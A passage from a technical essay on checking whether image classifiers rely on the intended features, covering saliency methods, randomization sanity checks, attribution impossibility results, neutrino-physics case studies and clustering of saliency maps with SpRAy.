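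where the outer sum runs over the units k that j feeds into, and the inner sum over every unit l that feeds into k. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received from below. LRP therefore divides up the score according to the route it took through the network.

Users of LRP often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and apply different rules in different layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used four rules in a single VGG-16 network. Two maps labelled "LRP" may therefore come from quite different calculations.

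LRP can also give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

Both networks output 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. In the first network, x₁ contributes 3 to the final sum and x₂ contributes −1; in the second, they contribute 2 and −1. If LRP gives no share to the constant, it assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients from zero give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Training could produce either network, so part of an LRP map may reflect how the network happens to compute its function.

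### The occlusion test

The occlusion test needs no access to the inside of the network. For each patch *P*, the auditor computes

*O*(*P*) = *S*(x) − *S*(x with *P* replaced),

which is how much the score falls when that patch is missing. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computation. Moving a 16-pixel patch across a 224-pixel picture in steps of 8 takes 729 runs of the network.

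Patch size matters because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A small patch may leave enough of the object visible for the score to stay high, but a large one can't show which part of the object mattered. Choosing what to fill the patch with is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a picture with altered pixels may look like nothing in the training data, so the score could fall for that reason alone. Binder and colleagues instead filled patches from a blurred copy of the picture, which removes texture but roughly keeps the colours. The altered pictures look less strange, but if a network relied on colour, its score would barely change.

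Hiding one patch at a time also misses cues that can substitute for each other. The invented classifier answers "horse" whenever it detects the agency's tag and otherwise relies on shape. In a tagged photo of a horse, hiding either the tag or the animal leaves the other cue visible, so the classifier still answers "horse". The map could therefore be nearly blank even though the classifier uses both cues.

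### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the trained network at all. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so if its maps look the same as the original network's, the maps can't be showing what the original learned about the classes.

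They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back, which produces crisp outlines. It failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

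Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Scrambling several blocks of layers left the outline of a bird visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as scrambling began at the top layers. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the input, and random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird still look something like a bird.

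Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no neural network, and its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps. A guided backpropagation map could therefore outline a muon track even if the network had learned nothing about muons.

### Objections to the test and repairs

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures confounds the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map for an untrained network may highlight it, just as a correct map for the trained network does. Two similar maps would then reveal little about the method.

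They designed tasks in which the trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle; one network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In a third, two photographs appeared side by side and only one determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, as the plain gradient did.

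So guided backpropagation can depend on the model, and its original failure does not justify a general ban. But auditors often work with the kind of picture on which it failed, a single object on an empty background. If an untrained network gives the same map for such a picture, the map is not evidence of what the network learned in training, whether the fault lies with the method or the task. Yona and Greenfeld also suspect that the corrected test is too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tested passed it.

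Binder and colleagues noticed that the weight-randomization test conflicts with another measure of quality. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded how fast the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, although they had done worse on the randomization test.

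They give two explanations. First, the usual similarity measures give noisy maps better scores. Two maps of pure random noise are about as dissimilar as possible, so a method that produces only noise scores excellently while describing nothing, and gradient maps are noisy. Second, scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Anything those layers filter out stays irrelevant, and their strongest signals tend to keep dominating. They prove that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, scrambling one layer may hardly alter the output, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either.

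Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether scrambling affects a method's maps, but shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass. Their second explanation doesn't fully explain why guided backpropagation failed, since its maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. This narrowed the largest gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a similarity scale for VGG-16. The second scrambles the whole network at once and drops the similarity measure. It computes

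(ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original),

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, a measure of how disorderly they are. A positive result means that scrambling made the map more disorderly, as it should if the original reflected something learned. None of ten methods was consistently the best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none reached the level of disorder of a random map.

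Grad-CAM originally passed the randomisation test on older network designs, but *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that it showed almost no sensitivity in randomisation checks of two vision transformers. It therefore makes sense to run the test on the network under audit instead of relying on published results.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines Earth-system models, uses sensible controls. It scrambles the model's weights with five random seeds, then compares the trained model's saliency maps with the scrambled models' maps, and both with the raw input. A trained model's map may be little more than a processed copy of the input if it resembles the input as closely as a scrambled model's map does.

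One similarity measure is not enough to compare maps, because smooth maps with no negative values get high cosine similarities almost automatically. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its versions before and after scrambling, which on its own would look like a clear failure. But the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

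Even a clear pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method's maps could change a lot when the weights are scrambled and still highlight the wrong pixels, so some researchers plant a known shortcut and check whether the maps reveal it.

### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley averages. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output at x minus the output at the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a collection of inputs). Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

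Two further premises must hold. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a wide range of piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second premise.

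Four functions of one input, any of which a small network could compute, illustrate the problem. The input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| \|x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x = 2 minus the output at x = 0. The first two functions both get 1, but only the second function's output changes when x changes slightly. The last two both get 0, and only one has an output that changes. You therefore can't tell from the attribution which functions are flat at x = 2.

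Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens generally. For any behaviour near x and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a network reacts to a feature. Let sensitivity be the auditor's chance of correctly answering "yes" for the least favourable network that reacts, and specificity the chance of correctly answering "no" for the least favourable network that does not. Then

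sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Guessing by coin toss, without using the map, gives a total of exactly 1. The theorem extends to groups of features, such as all the pixels in a watermark on an X-ray. A zero score on the horse agency's tag therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the tag, and a high score doesn't prove that a modest change to the tag would alter the output.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the networks that cause the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether the maps showed which features the output was sensitive to. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as poorly. However, the image experiments varied one pixel at a time, and a single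 pixel seldom matters much, so they are weaker evidence about a whole tag or lung.

The gradient still reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes, as the last column of the table illustrates. Most methods give the right answer for linear models. The theorem does not cover methods that lack either property, such as Grad-CAM and ordinary occlusion, but that is not evidence that they work. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model many times on inputs changed to suit that question.

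### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, with a computer-checked proof. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance in a model, and no ranking can have all three of these properties when features are strongly correlated:

- faithful, so that it matches what each trained model uses;
- stable, so that it stays the same after retraining with a new random seed;
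- complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

If two correlated features are interchangeable, some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first, and others produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking of the two features that stays the same across runs must be wrong about one of those models, unless it is a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

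They recommend averaging importance scores over 25 or more retrained models, which gives stable results and ranks interchangeable features equally. That suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data, but an auditor wants to know which features one particular network relies on. In the horse collection, tag and shape are strongly correlated, so an average over 25 networks could rank them equally even if the network being deployed relied on the tag alone.

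### Where the network is sensitive, and to what

Colour, texture and shape occupy the same pixels, so even a perfectly faithful map may not show which of them matters, as with the cat that had an elephant's skin. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their own method, Grad-CAM, finds the cat in a picture but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat. They combined it with guided backpropagation to bring out the stripes. That combination later failed the scrambling test, so stripes in such a map may appear simply because the cat has them, and they are weak evidence that the network uses stripes.

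Suppose every training picture shows either a red disc or a blue square on black, and a network computes its score for "disc" as the total red minus the total blue. Covering part of the disc with a black patch lowers the score, and covering the background does nothing, so the occlusion map shows the disc. Integrated gradients from a black baseline highlight the same pixels. Both maps look right for a network that recognises discs, but this one would also classify a red square as a disc. The plain gradient map is uniform, because making any pixel redder raises the score by the same amount, and this would puzzle an auditor who expected it to show the disc.

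Particle physicists face the same ambiguity with tracks and showers. A saliency map would highlight the track whether the network added up the total energy in the picture or measured how straight the track was. If the muons in the training data happened to have less energy than the electrons, both networks could classify well, and the auditor would see the expected highlights for either one.

The pattern of scores within an object sometimes seems to show which part of it the network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found positive scores at the edges of lesions and negative scores inside, and inferred that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. That is plausible, but a network that responded to local contrast might give a similar map without representing lesions as such.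 Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network applies to them. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change the boundary or the contrast while keeping the other fixed, then run the network again.

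## Reading the two together: a neutrino classifier

Physicists at the NOvA neutrino experiment use an image classifier to sort what their detector records. Aurisano and Whitehead present an embedding plot and an occlusion test for this classifier, and take them as signs that it relies on much the same features as a person sorting the images by hand. Both figures are consistent with that interpretation, but also with some less reassuring ones.

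### The detector and the classes

Neutrinos are very light particles with no electric charge. They come in three types, or flavours (electron, muon and tau), and can change flavour as they travel. To measure these changes, the NOvA experiment sends a beam of mostly muon neutrinos from Fermilab, near Chicago, to a 14,000-ton detector 810 km away in Minnesota.

The detector is a stack of 896 planes, each with 384 plastic cells filled with a liquid that glows when a charged particle crosses it. The cells run vertically in one plane and horizontally in the next, so every event gives two pictures, a top view and a side view. Neutrinos produce no light, so physicists infer a neutrino's flavour from the particles that emerge when it strikes an atomic nucleus. The neutrino turns into its charged partner in a charged-current interaction, but in a neutral-current interaction it remains a neutrino and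 leaves no visible sign of its flavour.

| Class | Particles produced | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Muon neutrino | A muon, plus debris from the nucleus | A long, thin track |
| Electron neutrino | An electron, plus debris | A wide shower |
| Tau neutrino | A tau, which decays at once in one of several ways, plus debris | Varies with the decay |
| Neutral current | Debris only, often pions | Short tracks, showers or both |
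| Cosmic ray | Usually a single muon from the atmosphere | A track with little else |

Neutral pions are the hardest particles to distinguish from electrons, because they decay into two photons and a photon's shower looks much like an electron's. But an electron starts depositing energy at the collision point, while a photon is invisible until it turns into an electron and a positron, which leaves a gap before the shower.

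*A Convolutional Neural Network Neutrino Event Classifier* (Aurisano, Radovic and colleagues, 2016) describes the network. Its input is a pair of pictures, each 100 planes by 80 cells, covering a window about 14.5 m long and 4.2 m wide. The window starts at the first plane with a signal and is centred on the median cell. This cropping removes most of the information about where the event happened in the detector, so the network can't easily use position as a shortcut. A separate branch of convolutional layers processes each picture, and the branches merge before the final layer. The team used 4.7 million simulated events, 80% of them for training. When tuned to detect electron neutrinos, the network selected 49% of them, compared with 35% for NOvA's earlier method, with similar purity.

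### The plot and the occlusion test

The feature vector has 1,024 numbers. Aurisano and Whitehead plot many of these vectors with t-SNE and report that events on the right consist mostly of a long track and events on the left mostly of a shower. The number of separate objects in an event increases from bottom to top.

Muon neutrinos and electron neutrinos are well separated, with neutral-current events between them. This makes physical sense because a charged pion can look like a muon and a neutral pion can look like an electron. Cosmic rays are mostly at the lower right, where single tracks belong. Tau neutrinos are in the top half and overlap the other three neutrino classes.

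For the occlusion test, they took one electron-neutrino event in which the struck nucleus had broken up into many pions, and set one 5 by 5 square of pixels to zero at a time. The electron-neutrino score fell only when the square covered the area near the start of the electron's shower, not when it hid any of the pions. They found this reassuring because simulations usually describe the debris from the nucleus less realistically than the electron.

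Setting pixels to zero is less artificial here than in a photograph, since most cells record nothing in any given event. The square is also large enough to make an electron look like a photon. Its five pixels along the beam cover about 73 cm. Showers develop over a distance called the radiation length, which is about 37 cm in this detector, based on figures in *Systematic Uncertainties and Cross-Checks for the NOvA Joint νμ+νe Analysis* (Gandrajula and Groh, 2018). Erasing the first 73 cm of an electron's shower therefore leaves a picture much like that of a photon that travelled two radiation lengths before converting. The network's score fell, as expected if it relied on the gap.

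### From the figures to the hand scanner

Before electronic detectors, trained people called hand scanners found and measured particle tracks on photographs. Aurisano and Whitehead write that, in broad terms, the plot suggests the network relies on "similar topological features to what a hand scanner might use", and that the occlusion result is consistent with how a scanner would classify the event. To get from the figures to a network that is safe to use on real neutrinos, a reader has to accept six things:

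1. Events are arranged in the plot by track or shower and by number of objects.
2. The network computes those properties, and not others that go along with them.
3. It uses them to decide the flavour.
4. Other electron-neutrino events would give similar occlusion maps.
5. The start of the shower matters because of what a scanner would see there.
6. Real showers start the way simulated ones do.

Some of the plot's arrangement can't be interpreted. t-SNE uses only the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring the plot makes it no worse, and its axes have no meaning until somebody assigns one. Aurisano and Whitehead named the axes after looking at sample events, but they don't report how many events fit their description. That would be easy to count, because the simulation records which particles each event produced. The order of the classes is firmer evidence, because the colours come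 from the labels and no rotation would move the neutral-current events out from between the other two groups. But a table of the network's errors would also show which classes it confuses.

Other properties could produce the same arrangement, and energy is the obvious candidate for the vertical direction. A neutrino needs at least 3.4 GeV to make a tau, which is near the top of the range NOvA detects, and more energetic collisions tend to produce more particles. Tau neutrinos would therefore be near the top of the plot whether the feature vectors recorded the number of objects or just the total light. Colouring the dots by energy, one class at a time, would help to distinguish these explanations.

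Even if the network counts objects, it may not use the count to decide the flavour. Aurisano and colleagues trained it on 13 classes, made up of four kinds of interaction for each charged-current flavour and one neutral-current class. The four kinds differ mainly in how complicated the debris is, so the network has to represent that complexity to tell them apart. The researchers then added up the probabilities of the four electron-neutrino classes to get the electron-neutrino score.

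This can also explain why the plot varies with the number of objects even though hiding the pions doesn't change the score. Suppose hiding one pion changes the four probabilities from 0.02, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.03 to 0.02, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.03. The network's estimate of the interaction changes a good deal, but the probabilities sum to 0.95 both times, so the occlusion map is blank at that spot.

Relying on a single event is a more serious weakness. If half of all electron-neutrino events gave strange maps, one event drawn at random would still look fine half the time. If one in ten did, 20 random events would all look fine about 12% of the time, and 100 would almost never all look fine. Aurisano and Whitehead also don't say how they chose the event. An event with many pions is also a poor choice for showing that pions don't matter, because hiding one leaves the others in view. Hiding every pion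 at once would be a better test.

The map doesn't show why the start of the shower matters, either. An electron makes a single thin track before its shower spreads out, and the track begins where the debris begins. The square covers both the track and the point where it begins, so the score could have fallen because a gap appeared, because the thin track disappeared, or because the picture lost some light.

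Better evidence about the gap comes from another NOvA network, which identifies single particles. In *Context-Enriched Identification of Particles with a Convolutional Network for Neutrino Events*, Psihas, Niner and colleagues (2019) trained one version on pictures of the particle alone and another that also received pictures of the whole event, where the point of collision is usually visible. With the whole event, the share of electrons mistaken for photons fell by about 5 percentage points, and the share of photons mistaken for electrons fell by about 3. We would expect this if the network had learned to use the gap, but the rest of the event also contains other clues.

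The sixth assumption matters most for the physics, and neither figure can test it. If the simulation made the first few cells of every electron shower slightly too bright, a network could learn to recognise electrons by that excess. Showers would still be on the left of the plot, and the occlusion map would still highlight the start of the shower. A physicist would approve of both figures, but the network would do worse on real neutrinos. Aurisano and Whitehead warn that such networks can learn incorrect details from an imperfect simulation.

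NOvA has tested this with real data, as Gandrajula and Groh describe. The collaboration took real muon-neutrino events, deleted the muon and inserted a simulated electron with the same starting point, direction and energy. It did the same with simulated events and compared the fraction of each that the network selected. The selection efficiencies agreed at the 2% level. This is much stronger evidence that unrealistic debris does little harm than the occlusion map provides, because the test covers many events and measures the effect. But the electron is simulated in both samples, so the test would miss a flaw in the simulated start of its shower.

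NOvA checks the shower itself using cosmic-ray muons, some of which produce real showers as they cross the detector. *Recent Results of Electron-Neutrino Appearance Measurement at NOvA* (2016) reports that these showers also confirmed the agreement between data and simulation. Many of them begin with a photon that the muon emitted, and none begins with a neutrino collision, so they are a better test of the body of a shower than of the few cells highlighted in the occlusion map.

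Cosmic rays raise a similar problem for the plot. *First measurement of neutrino oscillation parameters using neutrinos and antineutrinos by NOvA* (2019) trained its network on simulated neutrinos and real cosmic rays. Anything that distinguishes real pictures from simulated ones, such as a pattern of electronic noise, would then predict the label "cosmic ray". If the plotted network was trained the same way, its cosmic rays might form a group partly because they come from real data. Adding real neutrino events to the plot would test this by showing whether they fall near the simulated neutrinos or the cosmic rays.

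Aurisano and Whitehead claim only that the figures offer "additional assurance of reasonableness", because the figures can be judged only by eye and there is no general figure of merit. For a final measurement, they rely on running the network on deliberately varied simulations.

### What other physicists show

Psihas and colleagues also published a t-SNE plot, without saliency maps. They marked five regions where particle types separate well and five where they mix, and printed an example from each. This is more useful than colours alone, because readers can judge whether the mixed events look ambiguous. Electrons overlapped with photons, and pions with protons, as physicists expected. They left out every particle that travelled more than five metres, over 95% of which are muons, so the separation of muons doesn't depend on the longest tracks.

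IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, has 5,160 light sensors on 86 strings in a cubic kilometre of ice. Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube*, used three networks to search 9.7 years of data for tau neutrinos from space. They found seven candidates, with an expected background of about 0.5. A tau neutrino can produce two bursts of light, one where it collides and produces a tau, and one where the tau decays. Earlier IceCube searches looked for this double pulse in individual sensors.

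They published gradient maps for all seven candidates, so the maps were not cherry-picked. These maps are for the network that separates tau neutrinos from events with a single burst. The gradient is small where the light is bright and large along the leading and trailing edges, and they conclude that the score is sensitive to the overall shape of the light. They also correctly note that bright regions contribute to the score, even though small changes there have little effect on it.

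For an auditor who had written down "double pulse" as the intended cue, these maps would have been inconclusive at best. Abbasi and colleagues therefore altered the candidates that had a prominent double pulse, merging the two peaks into one. No candidate dropped out of the selection, so the networks evidently did not need the double pulse, which physicists had explicitly searched for. The networks can still be correct, because the two bursts also affect the pattern of light across many sensors.

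The candidates were also bunched in depth near a layer of dusty ice. The maps would not have revealed this bunching, which differed from expectation by about three standard deviations. Depth is one of the two axes of the input pictures, so a network could in principle have learned something about that layer. Abbasi and colleagues removed the layer's sensors from the nearby candidates, and separately shifted their signals by 300 nanoseconds. Neither change affected the networks' response. When they loosened the selection, five more events appeared and were more spread out in depth. They concluded that the bunching was consistent with chance.

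The XENONnT experiment uses several tons of liquid xenon to look for rare events, including a hypothetical form of radioactive decay called neutrinoless double-beta decay. The decay would deposit its energy at one spot, while a background gamma ray usually scatters at several. In *Enhancing Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay Sensitivity of Liquid-Xenon Time Projection Chamber*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell the two apart by the shape of a light pulse over time. The network rejected 62% of simulated background events while keeping 90% of the signal.

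The paper shows gradient maps for two pulses chosen as representative, one that scored 0.90 and one that scored 0.24. The highest values are on fluctuations and on the rising and falling edges. The paper concludes that the network focuses mainly on structured features and not on random noise. Its introduction goes further and says the maps reveal that the network's power comes from the underlying physics. Two hand-picked pulses can't support either claim. The researchers had 40,000 simulated test events and could easily have made thousands of maps.

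The better evidence is a comparison of real and simulated events. For three kinds of event, the classifier's scores had similar distributions in both, and the fraction of events accepted differed by at most 3%. This makes a damaging simulation artefact less likely, whatever the maps look like.

The IceCube and XENONnT maps both highlight edges. Edges may well be the right place to look for overlapping pulses, but many image filters respond most strongly to edges whether or not they are trained. Comparing these maps with maps from a copy of each network with scrambled weights would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

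### What averaging many maps adds

NOvA physicists have since tried to go beyond single events. In *Interpretable Joint Event-Particle Reconstruction for Neutrino Physics at NOvA*, Shmakov, Yankelevich and colleagues (2023) built a network that classifies the whole event and each of its particles together. The network is a transformer, which weighs every particle against the others. It classified events with about 90% accuracy, similar to the existing classifier, and identified particles better than its predecessor.

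They found gradient maps of individual events very noisy, partly because fewer than 1% of the pixels are above zero. They therefore combined many maps in four steps:

1. For each particle, average the gradients over several slightly noisy and blurred copies of the picture.
2. Shift and rotate the map so that the particle starts at the top centre and travels straight down.
3. Keep only particles with tracks shorter than 50 pixels and energies below 4 GeV, so that obvious differences such as length do not dominate.
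4. Average the maps for each type of particle.

They also subtracted one average map from another to show where light makes the network favour, say, a photon over an electron. Light far from the starting point favoured a photon, as expected if photons leave a gap. The average muon map extended further along the track than the others and stayed flat through its middle third. The gap therefore appears in a different network, with a different saliency method and in an average over many particles. Together with the results of Psihas and colleagues, this is stronger evidence that NOvA's networks use the gap than the original occlusion map was.

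The third step is worth copying because, if long tracks had stayed in, the muon map would have shown mainly a difference that nobody doubts. But Shmakov and colleagues overreach when they say that the network discovers fundamental principles of particle physics. The simulation already contained those principles, and the maps show only that the network is sensitive to some of their consequences.

If the noise in each map is independent, averaging 10,000 maps reduces it to a hundredth of the noise in one. Averaging also prevents the author from choosing a flattering example. Without alignment, the average would be a blur, because particles start at different places and travel in different directions.

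But averaging can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a network uses the start of the shower in 95% of events and a faulty cell at a fixed place in the picture in the other 5%. In a plain average, the faulty cell would get about a twentieth of the weight. Alignment makes it fainter still, because shifting and rotating each map moves the cell to a different place. If those positions were spread evenly over 50 pixels, each would get about a thousandth of the weight. Step 2 assumes that whatever matters is attached to the particle, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Showing an unaligned average beside the aligned one would make a fixed cue easier to see.

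Averaging the maps doesn't remove errors common to all the events. If every simulated electron shower started too brightly, the average map would highlight the start of the shower more cleanly than any single map could.

### Four possible results

With expectations written down in advance, an auditor can end up in any of four situations.

| Embedding plot | Saliency maps | What this suggests | Example |
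|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | As expected | No visible shortcut. One could still lie within the highlighted region or affect all the data | NOvA's event classifier |
| As expected | Not as expected | A shortcut that goes with the class, or a saliency method that misleads on this network | The invented tag classifier, if every horse picture had a tag |
| Not as expected | As expected | The wrong property of the right region, classes that really overlap, or distortion by t-SNE | Tissue images that group by medical centre because of how each centre stains them |
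| Not as expected | Not as expected | Failed training, a shortcut, or a wrong expectation | A network with random weights |

When only the maps look wrong, the auditor should first scramble the network's weights to check the saliency method, and then alter the highlighted region to see whether the predictions change. When only the plot looks wrong, nearest-neighbour counts on the feature vectors will show whether t-SNE caused the problem. In the tissue example, the stain covers the same cells that a pathologist would examine, so a map could look right even if the classifier relies on the stain.

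If the embedding plot and saliency map both look wrong, accuracy on new data from another source can help explain why. Low accuracy suggests that training failed or the network learned a shortcut, while high accuracy makes it more likely that the network found a valid cue the expert did not list.

A single network can also give different results for different classes. NOvA's tau neutrinos belong in the third row if an auditor expected every class to form its own group. Aurisano and Whitehead attribute this result to the label, which covers several kinds of decay that look quite different, and they suggest changing it.

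## Grouping saliency maps across a whole dataset

An auditor who reads a random sample of saliency maps can easily miss a shortcut that appears in only a few images. If the shortcut appears in 2% of a class's images, a random sample of 20 maps from that class has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of containing no examples of it. The auditor would need 149 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single strange map is easy to dismiss, and the auditor would need 313 maps for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least three times.

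The usual version of ImageNet, a photograph collection that many researchers train on, has 1,000 classes, so looking at 149 maps per class would mean looking at 149,000 maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in which a program sorts all the maps for a class into groups of similar ones and a person then looks at a few from each group.

### How SpRAy sorts the maps

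The auditor picks one class and computes a saliency map for each of its images. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but the later steps work with any saliency method. The auditor then shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the scores inside each cell. This makes all the maps the same size and reduces the effect of small shifts. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

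Each map is now a list of 400 numbers, so the program can measure the distance between any two. It builds a graph by linking maps that are close neighbours:

*w*(i,j) is 1 if either map i is among the *k* nearest to map j or map j is among the *k* nearest to map i, and 0 otherwise.

For *n* maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to log *n*, which is about 6 for 300 maps. A group of maps unlike the others will have few links to the rest of the graph. To find such groups, the program computes the graph Laplacian,

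*L* = *D* − *W*,

where *W* is the table of all the *w*(i,j), and *D* has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *v* is a list with one number per map, then

*v* · *Lv* = Σ (*v*(i) − *v*(j))²,

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. It is zero only when linked maps always have the same number. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, *v* can take one value on the first piece and a different value on the second, and the sum will still be zero.

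An eigenvector of *L* is a list that *L* only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces. In real data a few stray links usually join the pieces, so some of the zeros become small positive numbers. The program looks for an eigengap, a sudden jump after the small eigenvalues.

Suppose three maps highlight a tag and three highlight a horse, and each map has links to the other two of its kind.

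| Links between the two groups | Eigenvalues of *L* | Groups indicated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| One | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2 |
| All possible | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

In the second row, the eigenvector for eigenvalue 0.44 has the entries 1, 1 and 0.56 for the tag maps and −0.56, −1 and −1 for the horse maps, so the sign alone separates the groups. With real data, the program describes each map by its entries in the first few eigenvectors, then clusters the maps with a method such as k-means. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, *D*^(−1/2) *L* *D*^(−1/2), so that they could compare classes of different sizes. They used a t-SNE plot, with one dot per map, only to display the groups.

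SpRAy has trouble isolating very small groups. Each map links to at least *k* others, so a group of *k* maps or fewer must link to the rest of the graph. In a class of 100 images, a shortcut in 2% of them affects two images. With *k* at about 5, each of the two has at least four links to ordinary maps. In a class of 1,000, there would be 20 such images and *k* would be about 7, so the group could have no links to the rest. Delzer and Bender, who used SpRAy's groups as labels for correcting classifiers, report that it works poorly when groups are severely unequal in size and when the features are complex.

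### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to the "horse" maps from the older of their two models, the Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007. They found four strategies. One group of maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping scene. In the other two groups, the classifier relied on the copyright tag, in upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because fitting pictures of different shapes into the same grid moves it to different places.

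The photographs themselves clustered by scene and colour, so grouping them did not isolate the tag. The deep network's maps did not form a tag group either, as expected for a network that did not use the tag.

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual maps, so they were testing the grouping method on a case with a known answer. The test was also fairly easy, because the tag appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and 20 random horse maps would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Yet the benchmark had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tag. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by cutting it out of a picture and pasting it into another.

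Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the deep network's maps for all 20 classes by hand and found nothing wrong with "aeroplane". But when they grouped the maps, they discovered that the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps and that one small group of maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture.

The cause was padding added to the images during preparation. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

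They checked this by filling the strips in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures, and random noise lowered it most. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. Most of the relevance was still on the aeroplane itself, so the network did not depend mainly on the border. Manual inspection may have missed the problem because a faint band at the edge of one map looks like noise, though it is harder to ignore when a whole group of maps has it.

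### Scoring a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can examine every set of eigenvalues. For ImageNet, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, replaced this step with a score. Their program divides the maps of each class into clusters several times, with a different number of clusters each time, and measures how well the clusters separate. If *x*(i) is map i's entry in a single eigenvector, μ(k) the average for cluster k and μ the overall average, it compares

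between = Σ (μ(k) − μ)² and within = Σ (*x*(i) − μ(k))²,

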